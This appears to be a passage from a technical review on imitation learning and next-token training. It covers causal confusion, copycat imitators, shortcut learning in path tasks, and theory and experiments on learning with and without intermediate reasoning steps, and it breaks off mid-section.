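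Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly whether it matters who appears to have made a statement. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error) / (accuracy after user's error)
```

The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent. A model would object if a user said that 1 + 1 is 3, but if the same claim appeared in its own reply, it would end its turn without correcting it.

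Self-delusion means failing to distinguish one's own words from an informed person's. Tsui's models could tell their own words from the user's, but they scrutinised their own less. They also had the knowledge they needed, because they could do the sums. Tsui attributes this blind spot to polished training examples, most of which contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. On this account, the blind spot arises more because writers leave out their corrections than because they leave out what they know.

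The 64.5 per cent figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had actually made, but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To vary the error rate, they rewrote the model's earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

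The prompt contains every number in this task, so no information is hidden. The inference about who is acting fits better, because a text full of mistakes probably has a careless author who will keep making them. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. But a model could also be continuing a pattern without inferring anything about an author.

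Researchers have also given language models bandit problems like Ortega's. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that models tend to repeat whichever action is most frequent in the history, even when the history shows a better one. Reinforcement learning weakened this tendency but didn't remove it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose between two arms that gave rewards equally often. They almost always started with the arm labelled X, and an early win made them more likely to stay with it, whereas people split their choices about evenly. Sticking to one arm doesn't reduce the expected reward when both are equal, so this shows persistence rather than a failure to learn.

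None of these experiments varied how much the writers of the training text knew, though doing so would distinguish self-delusion from copying, consistency and missing corrections. If self-delusion is the cause, a model should rely more on its own guesses when trained on text by better-informed writers, even if its guesses are no better. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical language models on text by informed and uninformed writers, much as Swamy and colleagues varied the expert's error rate in the bandit.

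Models trained to reason before answering are less prone to some of these errors. Tsui found that their blind spot was small or even negative, and Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected by errors in their history. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts could have this effect, as the theory predicts, but there are simpler explanations. The Qwen3 models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when working out a new one, and Tsui removed most of the blind spot in ordinary models, without any training, by adding the word "Wait" after the error.

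## When the imitator picks the wrong cause

A recording can contain the real cause of an expert's action and still mislead an imitator, because it doesn't show which detail the expert responded to. A camera image from a car might show a pedestrian, a shop front and the dashboard. The driver braked because of the pedestrian, but the recording only pairs the whole image with braking. If something else in the image predicts braking just as well, the imitator may rely on that instead, an error called causal confusion. The case of the engineer's missing fault code is different because the log didn't contain the real cause.

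### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two imitators that have identical networks and learn from the same drives. One sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions accurately, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

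That rule works on the recordings because a driver who brakes usually keeps braking for a while, so the light is already on in every image of the braking after the first. But when the imitator is driving, the light comes on only if the imitator brakes, so an imitator that waits for the light never starts braking.

Now suppose a passenger could switch the light on and off by hand while a person drove. The driver would ignore it, so

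```
p(brake | light on)  >  p(brake | do(light on))  =  p(brake)
```

The light and the braking occur together because they share a cause in the previous moment, when the driver was already braking for the same pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether statistics could identify the real causes from recordings alone. They used MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added the previous action to the imitator's input. The two real causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action, which was irrelevant, gave 0.65. A standard method measures how much information each feature adds once the previous moment is known. All three added at most 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The method fails here because the car's position and speed follow almost entirely from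 the previous moment, so someone has to intervene to find the real causes.

### One input too many

De Haan and colleagues tested how much harm an irrelevant input could do by running the same comparison in MountainCar, in Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. One imitator received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The other received random noise instead or, in the Atari games, the original screen.

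All the imitators had almost no error on held-back recordings. The scores of those that weren't shown the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were shown it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the imitator shown the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

### Better prediction, worse driving

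The driving results described earlier, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The expert was the navigation system of the game Grand Theft Auto V, which supplied 2.5 million frames of driving. The imitators received a front view and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians, and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. Some versions of the plan also showed the car's recent path.

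| Overhead plan | Recent path shown? | Prediction loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North always at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North always at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

The paper calls the loss "perplexity", but it is the usual logarithmic loss, so lower is better. An intervention means the game's own driver took over after the car had been stopped for 30 seconds. De Haan and colleagues reproduce only the first two rows, but the effect on distance was larger in the other two.

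The recent path improved prediction because it showed what the car had been doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. Suppose an expert switches between braking and accelerating once every 100 frames. An imitator that gives a probability of 0.99 to repeating the last action has an average loss of 0.056. Another imitator ignores the past, watches the traffic lights, and gives the right action a probability of 0.9 in every frame, for a loss of 0.105, almost twice as high. But if both choose the likeliest action, the first will always repeat its last one, so once stopped at a red light it will never move again.

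The best predictor would use both the traffic lights and the last action. But once an imitator has learned to repeat the last action, learning about traffic lights improves its predictions only slightly, and almost all of that improvement comes from one frame in 100.

Wang and colleagues blamed the poor driving on overfitting to the expert's data. Extra inputs can also do harm in other ways. Adding a road map to the plan also shortened the distance between interventions, but it made the predictions slightly worse, so a shortcut can't fully explain that result.

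### Testing every candidate

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to learn many possible rules at once and then test them. If the input has n features, and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. The researchers train one network to cover them all.

1. For each training example, pick a random set of features, written as a string G of n zeros and ones.
2. Blank out the features marked zero, and give the network the rest along with G.
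3. Train the network to predict the expert's action as usual.

In symbols, the imitator for a given graph is

```
π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)
```

where X is the full input, f is the network and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its zero or one. Changing G turns the same network into an imitator that relies on different features.

Several of these imitators may fit the recordings equally well, so choosing between them takes new evidence. One option is to ask the expert what to do in situations where the imitators disagree most. In the car example, that might be when the brake light is lit but the road is empty. The other option, which needs no expert, is to let the imitators attempt the task and record only the total reward from each attempt. Both options use a simple linear formula to estimate how much each feature helps or hurts, which avoids trying every possible graph. With 30 features, there would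 be more than a billion graphs.

Choosing by reward identified the true causes in both MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. GAIL, the practice-based method, needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on Hopper. Asking the expert also identified the true causes, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

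Images are harder because a single pixel isn't a meaningful cause. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number describing a separate aspect of the scene. Choosing by reward then improved play in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the imitator played as well as one that used the same compression but was never given the extra number. Asking the expert didn't help in these games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert isn't quite the same as scoring well.

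The method also depends on how cleanly the features separate. After de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the score fell from −137 to −145 when they chose by reward, and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert (scores closer to zero are better).

### Imitators that copy the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) focus on the expert's previous action, the irrelevant feature that seems to cause the most trouble. They expect a copycat problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can infer the previous action from its observations.

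Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. The imitators saw the positions of the robot's joints but not their speeds, so they needed two successive frames to judge how fast the robot was moving. From the same frames, they could also infer the expert's previous action. To measure how much the imitators copied earlier actions, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and in the Hopper task the prediction error was an eighth as large. Some imitators of a running robot never moved from their starting position.

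The paper's remedy uses only recordings, so the imitator neither questions an expert nor practices the task. It divides the imitator's network into two parts. The first turns the frames into a summary, and the second chooses an action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the expert's previous action from the summary, while training adjusts the first part to make that prediction difficult.

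Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next one, since the two are usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action as well, which trains the first part to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't reveal. Another penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

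| Method | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 275 | 363 |
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 |
| Two frames with the remedy | 1,086 | 1,296 |
| DAgger with 1,000 questions to the expert | 1,120 | 2,170 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 |

The figures are average rewards, and Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot. De Haan and colleagues' method scored 145 and 474 on these tasks, less than ordinary cloning from two frames. Wen and colleagues think it failed to separate the inputs into distinct features. Their own remedy scored 671 on a simulated humanoid, against the expert's 4,963, and it didn't yet bring a significant improvement when the imitator worked from images.

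In Hopper, the adversary without the extra penalty made the imitator's error on held-back recordings about ten times larger but raised the imitator's reward from 293 to 683.

### Is the problem really about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. A confounder distorts what an imitator learns when it is hidden, but they could find no hidden variables in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. In the braking example, the driver responds only to things in the image. So for any complete image X that appears in the recordings,

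```
p(action | X) = p(action | do(X))
```

The brake light is misleading only when considered apart from the rest of the image. A model that can represent the expert's behaviour would learn to ignore the light through ordinary cloning if it had unlimited recordings covering every combination of the light and the rest of the image.

Spencer and colleagues instead blame feedback and distribution shift. An imitator always makes some errors because its data are limited or its model is too simple. These errors compound if the imitator relies on something its own actions control.

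They found that ordinary cloning from 25 expert runs did well on seven standard simulated tasks. On Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 and the expert 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had found cloning to be weak, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. But the published scores are only for the standard tasks, so they don't show how well cloning works with a misleading extra input.

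Spencer and colleagues propose running the imitator in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to recordings of those situations. In theory this prevents errors from compounding, provided the expert sometimes visits every situation the imitator reaches. They could not demonstrate an improvement on the standard tasks because ordinary cloning already performed almost as well as the expert.

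De Haan and colleagues accept that the wrong feature does harm because of distribution shift, and Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. They disagree about cases like the brake light, where the answer depends on what the recordings contain. The useful images are those where the light doesn't match the road, such as when the pedestrian has just reached the kerb and the light is still on. More recordings should help if there are enough of these images, but if some combination of light and road never occurs, more recordings of the same kind won't help and someone has to create it. De Haan and colleagues' results fit either possibility, since some imitators caught up after many more demonstrations and others didn't.

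The problem persisted in November 2026. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) mention the dispute over its name and call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They say each known case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert.

They met it while adding a small network to a large robot model that they left unchanged. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes control, and the small network learns a correction to add to the large model's future actions:

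```
correction = person's action − large model's action
```

If the small network receives the large model's action as input, it can cancel that action by copying it with the sign reversed. It then has to learn the person's entire action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that this is the same learning problem as cloning the person directly. In simulated tests of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time on its own. Adding a small network that received the large model's action lowered the success rate to 40.0 per cent, while adding one that didn't receive it raised the rate to 95.0 per cent.

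Guo and colleagues argue that no amount of data removes the shortcut. Enough data might still remove the harm, because a good enough clone of the person would do the task well. Guo and colleagues themselves say the small network fails because it can't learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. Spencer and colleagues' explanation fits that failure at least as well as the causal one.

### A shortcut in written answers

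Language models can take a similar shortcut. In training by next-token prediction, a model is given the correct text up to each point, including the earlier part of the answer it is learning to write. This is called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a simple task to show how it can go wrong.

In a path-star graph, several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives the links in random order, along with the starting point and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from start to goal. Here is a small example with two paths.

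```
links:   6→59   29→41   12→6   8→17   29→12   59→2   41→8   17→33
start:   29
goal:    2
answer:  29  12  6  59  2
```

It is easier to solve by working backwards from 2. Only 59 leads to 2, only 6 leads to 59, only 12 leads to 6, and 12 comes straight after the start. The answer then lists the path forwards and leaves out the search, as the windmill proof does.

When the model learns to predict the 6, its input already includes "29 12", so it only has to find the link that starts at 12. It can predict every later point the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The shortcut doesn't help with the first step, because 29 leads to both 12 and 41 and only the goal determines which is right.

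The model could still learn the first step by discovering how to trace a path backwards, but training gives it very little guidance. Tracing a path takes a chain of operations, and if any of them is wrong, the answer usually is too. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and training doesn't reward the ones that are nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. The later points in the answer could have helped the model learn parts of the method, but it has already learned to predict them without using that method.

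Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until the models got every training example right, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models did no better than choosing a path at random. They were right roughly 50 per cent of the time with two paths and 20 per cent with five. This happened with transformers, including the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, a different kind of network. Given a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many paths, which were hard to train on.

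Reversing the answer fixed the problem. A model that writes the path from the goal back to the start never has to choose between links, because only one link leads into each point. Even small models trained from scratch then solved the task. The graph and the network had not changed, so the failure came from the order in which the model learned to write the answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the visible part of the answer with a meaningless symbol during training, so that the models had to predict every point from the graph alone. The models usually couldn't learn the task this way, but on some easier graphs they solved it, learning the end of the path before the beginning.

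### How general is the failure?

Later researchers have confirmed the result but disagree about what it means. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to the training objective, because a transformer can learn the solution after a simple change to what it has to predict.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that small models failed even on graphs with only nine points, and even with a constant supply of new examples. But several minor changes allowed ordinary next-token training to succeed. One was to hide some of the earlier points in the answer during training, or replace them with random ones. Another was to list each path's links in order, though still mixed with links from other paths.

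According to Frydenlund, the model needs practice on smaller parts of the problem. If it has to predict the 6 without seeing the 12, it can work back from the goal through 59, which is most of what the first step requires. Some of the changes helped without preventing the shortcut, so Frydenlund argues that the shortcut isn't the only cause of the difficulty. Frydenlund calls the broader claim against next-token prediction unfounded, or at least extremely limited.

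These experiments used graphs with two to five paths of at most 15 points, and the methods worked less well as the graphs grew. The results show that next-token training can solve the task, but not that it solves larger versions reliably. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected some workarounds to exist. They hadn't tested very large models and said it was unclear whether the failure affected ordinary text.

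Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the problem might affect stories. In their example, a hero's friend suddenly attacks him and later turns out to be a double agent acting under orders. An author would plan the explanation before writing the attack. A model in training sees the attack first, which makes the explanation easier to predict, so it may never learn to plan one in advance. They expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then force explanations onto them, but they didn't test this.

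Other researchers have changed what models learn to predict. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examines why predicting several future tokens at once helps with the path task, and notes that the task is easier when worked backward from the end. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead trains a model to predict its own next internal state. On simple synthetic stories, this model predicted the next token as well as an ordinary one did, while three methods that predict extra tokens made next-token prediction worse. Its internal states also carried more information than the other models' did about text up to 20 tokens ahead. This is some evidence that the model looks further ahead in prose, though it doesn't show that the model plans better stories.

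### Does the path task count as causal confusion?

In both the path task and the brake light example, the input contains the real basis for the expert's choice, but something left by the expert's earlier choices makes the next one easier to predict.

However, the path model's rule for the later steps is correct, unlike the rule of an imitator that brakes only when the brake light is on. The point after 12 is 6, and a model that receives the right first step can complete the path. But the rule doesn't help the model choose that first step, so it has to guess. The model's problem is closer to hidden computation, with a shortcut that removes most of the practice it needed.

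Distribution shift doesn't explain the first mistake either, because the model hasn't written anything yet and the graph is of a familiar kind. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the failure to this shift, but the shift matters only after the first step, when the model follows the wrong path to its end.

Unlike in the brake light example, the error in the path task shows up in the loss on held-back examples, but it may be easy to miss. With five paths, guessing the first step gives a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, and the later steps add almost nothing. The average over a four-step answer is 0.40 per token. If a 1,000-token proof depended on one such choice, the guess would add only 0.0016 to the average loss.

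## What it costs to learn without the intermediate steps

The path task showed that a model can have all the information it needs and still not learn to use it. The same can happen whenever a text gives a question and its answer but leaves out the computation in between. A network learns through many small adjustments, and these may never produce that computation.

### Easy solutions and hard ones

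For simple problems, Xiang and colleagues argue, textbooks leave out very little. The worked solution to a school algebra exercise is also a method, and a student who takes similar steps in the same order will reach the answer. An advanced proof isn't a method in this sense, because the author found it some other way and wrote it down afterwards. With q for the question, s for the written steps, a for the answer and z for the unwritten thoughts, the two cases are

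```
simple problem:   q → s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ → a
hard problem:     q → z₁ → z₂ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)
```

Textbooks print only what is inside the brackets. Written steps usually make an answer easier to predict, but here they only move the difficulty to the first step, because getting from the question q to the first step s₁ can take as much hidden computation as going straight from q to the answer a.

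A model trained without the intermediate steps can fail to learn to reach the conclusion for two reasons. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if the conclusion takes too much computation, no amount of training will let the model reach it directly. It's also possible that the network could reach the conclusion directly with the right weights, but training never finds them.

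Xiang and colleagues support their argument with results from HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems. Most language models of 2024 wrote solutions about as long as the human ones, as one would expect of systems that imitate finished solutions. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer. They also scored higher, and their lead mostly grew as the problems got harder. These results fit the argument, but o1 differed from the other models in more than the length of its reasoning.

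### Learning parity with and without the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved how large the second kind of difficulty can be. Their main example is a parity puzzle. The input is a string of d zeros and ones. Half of the positions are special, but the learner doesn't know which. The answer is whether the special positions contain an odd or even number of ones.

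Here is an example with eight positions, of which the second, third, fifth and eighth are special.

```
input:          1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1
special bits:     0 1   0     1
steps:          0 and 1 → odd,   0 and 1 → odd
answer:         odd and odd → even
```

The learner is given the input but not the line of special bits. After the input, it is given only "even" if it is trained on answers alone, or "odd, odd, even" if it is trained with the steps.

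With 32 positions, the answers alone are enough to solve the puzzle. Each example gives an equation about which positions are special, and somebody who knows the right algebra usually needs only slightly more than 32 examples. A neural network instead changes its settings a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces its errors. With parity it has no direction to follow, because a rule that uses 15 of the 16 special positions is right exactly half the time, the same as a coin toss.

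The steps help because each one depends on only two things. To explain the first step, a learner has to find the one pair of positions that fits every example, while a wrong pair fits half of them. When the text leaves steps out, the number of combinations to check grows quickly.

| Smallest group whose parity the text records | Possible groups among 32 positions |
|---|---|
| 2 positions | 496 |
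| 4 positions | 35,960 |
| 8 positions | 10,518,300 |
| All 16 (the answer only) | 601,080,390 |

The measure of difficulty that Wies and colleagues use also grows exponentially with the number of inputs behind each step, even though a network doesn't check groups one by one. Their proof has four parts.

1. Each step is a simple function. If a pair contains s ones, then 2s² − 4s + 1 equals 1 when s is even and −1 when s is odd.
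2. An earlier theorem about recurrent networks guarantees that training finds functions like this one. The number of updates it needs is polynomial in d, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of d.
3. During training the network receives the correct earlier steps, and in use it has only its own. But if it would get every step right given correct earlier steps, then its own steps are the correct ones. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. With 32 positions there are 15 steps, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent on each gives at most 1.5 per cent overall.
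4. Without the steps, another earlier theorem applies. For almost any choice of special positions, the network does hardly better than chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d.

The fourth part covers only training in which each update uses the exact average over all the data. Wies and colleagues note that networks can learn parity efficiently from small random batches if they start from specially designed settings. So they also prove a more general result that doesn't depend on the training method. A network can learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time if the training text records every elementary operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time learner to learn from answers alone.

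They also tested parity on a transformer the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. With 32 positions and no intermediate steps, it had learned nothing after more than two million updates, but it learned the task easily when given the steps.

No one writes down every elementary operation in a proof, and in the parity example the number of steps supplied grows with the length of the input. Wies and colleagues left open whether a few steps could give a similar advantage.

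### How many examples the steps save

Without the intermediate steps, parity takes a lot of computing time to learn, while other tasks take more examples. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied a learner that has to predict an expert's answer. The expert applies the same rule T times, adding one token each time, and the last token is its answer. The number of examples the learner needs can grow in proportion to T if it sees only the answers, but grows at most with the logarithm of T if it also sees the tokens in between.

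The steps help here because a chain of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 examples of the same rule being applied. If the expert used a different rule at every step, the learner would need a number of examples proportional to the chain's length, T, even if it saw the whole chain.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) sharpened both results in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They showed that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T when the steps are included. When the steps are missing, the number can grow with T at almost any rate between none and proportional, depending on the family of rules the expert's rule comes from. For some families, learning without the steps therefore takes almost no extra examples. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure of a family can predict in general whether growth will be slower than proportional.

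When the number of possible rules is finite, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee is the same with or without the intermediate steps, because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. Parity has a finite number of possible rules, so a few dozen examples are enough in principle. The steps can still affect computing time. If a program can quickly find a rule that fits single steps, it can also learn quickly from complete chains, but learning from answers alone may be slow.

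Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, put a number on how much a particular set of steps is worth. Suppose h* is the expert's rule and h is a wrong one. Their measure is

```
I = −ln P(h and h* give the same steps and the same answer)
```

where P is the probability over random inputs. To be fairly sure of ending up with a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a learner needs about

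```
with steps:      [ ln(number of possible rules) + ln(1/δ) ] / I
without steps:   [ ln(number of possible rules) + ln(1/δ) ] / ε
```

examples. Here δ is the chance of failure the learner accepts, and I is the value for whichever rule with an error above ε is hardest to tell from the expert's. The proof takes a few lines. A wrong rule agrees with the expert on one random example with probability at most e^(−I), and on m examples with probability at most e^(−mI). The learner needs enough examples to make this negligible for all the wrong rules together.

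Suppose a wrong rule gives a different answer from the correct rule on 1 per cent of inputs, but takes different steps on half of all inputs. Then ε is 0.01 and I is 0.69, so one example with steps is worth about 69 examples without them.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula on small automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states, and then accept or reject the string. The intermediate steps were the states the machine passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that including the steps would reduce the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy about 600-fold. In simulations, the reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a second kind of rule, the predicted reduction was sixfold and the simulated one was about fivefold. Most of the benefit in the automata came from the early part of each sequence of states.

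In this theory, learning from the expert's intermediate steps never hurts as long as one of the learner's possible rules reproduces both the steps and the answers. It can hurt if no rule fits the steps. In the extreme case, some rules get every answer right, but all of them get the steps wrong on every example. The learner then can't tell good rules from bad ones by matching the steps, and would do better to ignore the steps.

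All these theorems assume that the learner sees exactly what the expert's rule produced at each step. Even human writing that keeps the false starts doesn't meet this condition, so the guarantees don't apply to it directly.

### Early experiments with recorded steps

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained small models with and without a record of an expert's process. The models were far less capable than current ones, but the experiments were unusually well controlled because the expert was a program that could print every step it took.

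Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, used mazes. The expert found its way with breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start one square at a time in every direction, then traces the route back from the goal. Where behavioural cloning predicts the expert's move a straight from the maze s, procedure cloning first predicts a series of snapshots of the search, x₀ to x_L, and then the move:

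```
behavioural cloning:   −log p(a | s)
procedure cloning:     −log p(x₀ | s) − Σ log p(xₗ | earlier snapshots, s) − log p(a | snapshots, s)
```

When the imitator is used, it receives only the maze and has to produce the snapshots itself. On large mazes not seen in training, procedure cloning reached the goal 100 per cent of the time and behavioural cloning 0 per cent. Both did well on the training mazes, so behavioural cloning could represent the right moves but had learned them only for those mazes.

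A third imitator learned to predict the snapshots as a side task but didn't use them to choose its move. This helped in small mazes but not in large ones, so the steps were most useful when the imitator used them to choose its move. The mazes also suited the method, because each snapshot follows from the previous one by simple changes to neighbouring squares, which an image-processing network can learn easily.

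The advantage was smaller in a simulation where two robot arms sweep particles into bowls. There, the recorded step was the point the expert was moving towards. Procedure cloning scored 83.9 per cent, against 78.2 for the best earlier method. Yang and colleagues add that somebody has to decide how to write down the expert's procedure, which may take trial and error.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether it is better to learn from clean solutions or from messy searches. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, a clean solution for making 49 from 4, 6, 7 and 9 is 9 × 4 = 36, 36 + 7 = 43, 43 + 6 = 49. A search might start with 7 × 6 = 42, get stuck at 47, and go back.

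"Stream of Search" compares two identical models with 250 million parameters, trained on the same 500,000 problems with the same number of updates. One was trained on the best solution to every problem. The other was trained on searches that used 12 simple strategies and found a solution only 57 per cent of the time. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 per cent and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73 per cent.

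The first model had therefore seen 285,000 correct solutions and the second 500,000, which makes the result more striking. But the searching model can try many combinations before settling on one, while the other writes a single solution. Some of its lead may come from these extra attempts, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from what the model learned about searching.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, isolated the effect of mistakes in the training solutions. They used two training sets of computer-generated problems modeled on school word problems, in which the model has to work out quantities in the right order. Every problem in both sets came with a full step-by-step solution, but the solutions in one set also contained false starts. With a certain probability at each step, the program generating the solution began to calculate a quantity that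 depended on something still unknown, then inserted a marker for going back and continued correctly.

Both training sets contained the same number of tokens, so the models trained on solutions with mistakes were trained on fewer problems, but they still did better. When the chance of a false start was set at one half, accuracy rose from 78 to 94 per cent on problems that needed 23 operations, although the training problems needed at most 15.

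Although the model learned by imitation, it mostly didn't copy the mistakes in its training data. When false starts appeared there with a probability of 20 per cent, the trained model made fewer than 0.3 of them per problem on average. A correct step was still the more likely continuation at each point, and the model usually produced it.

Writers usually delete the errors they notice, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that making up for this later takes a lot of training. A model trained only on error-free solutions could detect its errors with 99 per cent accuracy after a very light adjustment. Letting it go back and try again whenever it detected one raised its accuracy on the problems only from 78 to 80 per cent. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters is a common way to save money, but doing this with solutions that included corrections brought no significant improvement.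 Retraining all the parameters on such solutions worked, but took as much data as the original training.

Tsui's result looks more hopeful, since a few thousand examples with corrections removed most of one model's blind spot for its own errors. The difference may arise because ordinary pretraining text contains at least some visible corrections, while the models Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had been pretrained on text without any.

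### Copying another model's answers or its reasoning

Distillation lets researchers study the same question at a larger scale, because developers can train a student model on a teacher model's answers with or without the reasoning behind them. In 2023, developers largely had to train students without that reasoning. That year, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's replies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The models learned ChatGPT's style better than its accuracy. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

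Two years later, developers were routinely training small models on the reasoning traces of larger ones. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), which used this method, cites work on DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that the method works better than reinforcement learning on the small model alone. The contrast with the disappointing results of 2023 doesn't show that the traces were responsible for this success, because the teacher models, the student models and the questions had also changed.

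In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained student models on one set of outputs or the other. The reasoning outputs were 5 to 20 times as long, so a developer who trains on them could have used the same amount of computing for a larger student trained on plain answers.

With that cost included, reasoning traces were worth the money only for open-ended tasks and only for student models with at least 7 billion parameters. Even then, students got most of the gain in accuracy when 25 to 50 per cent of their training data contained reasoning. The study shows that for many tasks a larger model can make up for missing steps at the same price or less. This is consistent with the view that traces teach a student of a given size more, since the study measures value for money.

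*NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that a teacher's reasoning carried over best from difficult examples that required long chains of steps and varied strategies. We would expect this from the theory, because easy questions involve little hidden computation.

A correct trace can also be poor training material. *TraceForge* (2026) compared student models trained on the same answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, paired with reasoning that different systems had written to go with them. On two programming tests, students scored 59.15 and 60.05 with one set of traces, and 3.66 and 6.61 with another. With a different teacher, replacing its own reasoning with a version in the style of the student's model family added 3.7 and 7.1 points. The paper describes less effective traces as generic in tone, divided into numbered steps that the student's family never uses, and often restating the answer instead of deriving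 it. On three knowledge tests that required no reasoning, the choice of traces made almost no difference.

### When correct steps made training worse

In *Reasoning Core* (August 2026), Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler reported a case in which including the intermediate steps did harm. They built 50 programs that generate problems in mathematics, logic, planning and other areas, as extra training material for small language models. For some tasks, they replaced the bare answer with a transcript of the algorithm that solves the problem.

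In the parsing task, a model received a small invented grammar and a string, and had to work out how the grammar produces the string. The transcript listed, in order, the operations of the Earley parser, a standard algorithm for this. In the path-finding task, the transcript followed breadth-first search, or Dijkstra's algorithm when the links had different lengths, and included every expansion of the search, every update to a distance and every choice of a previous point.

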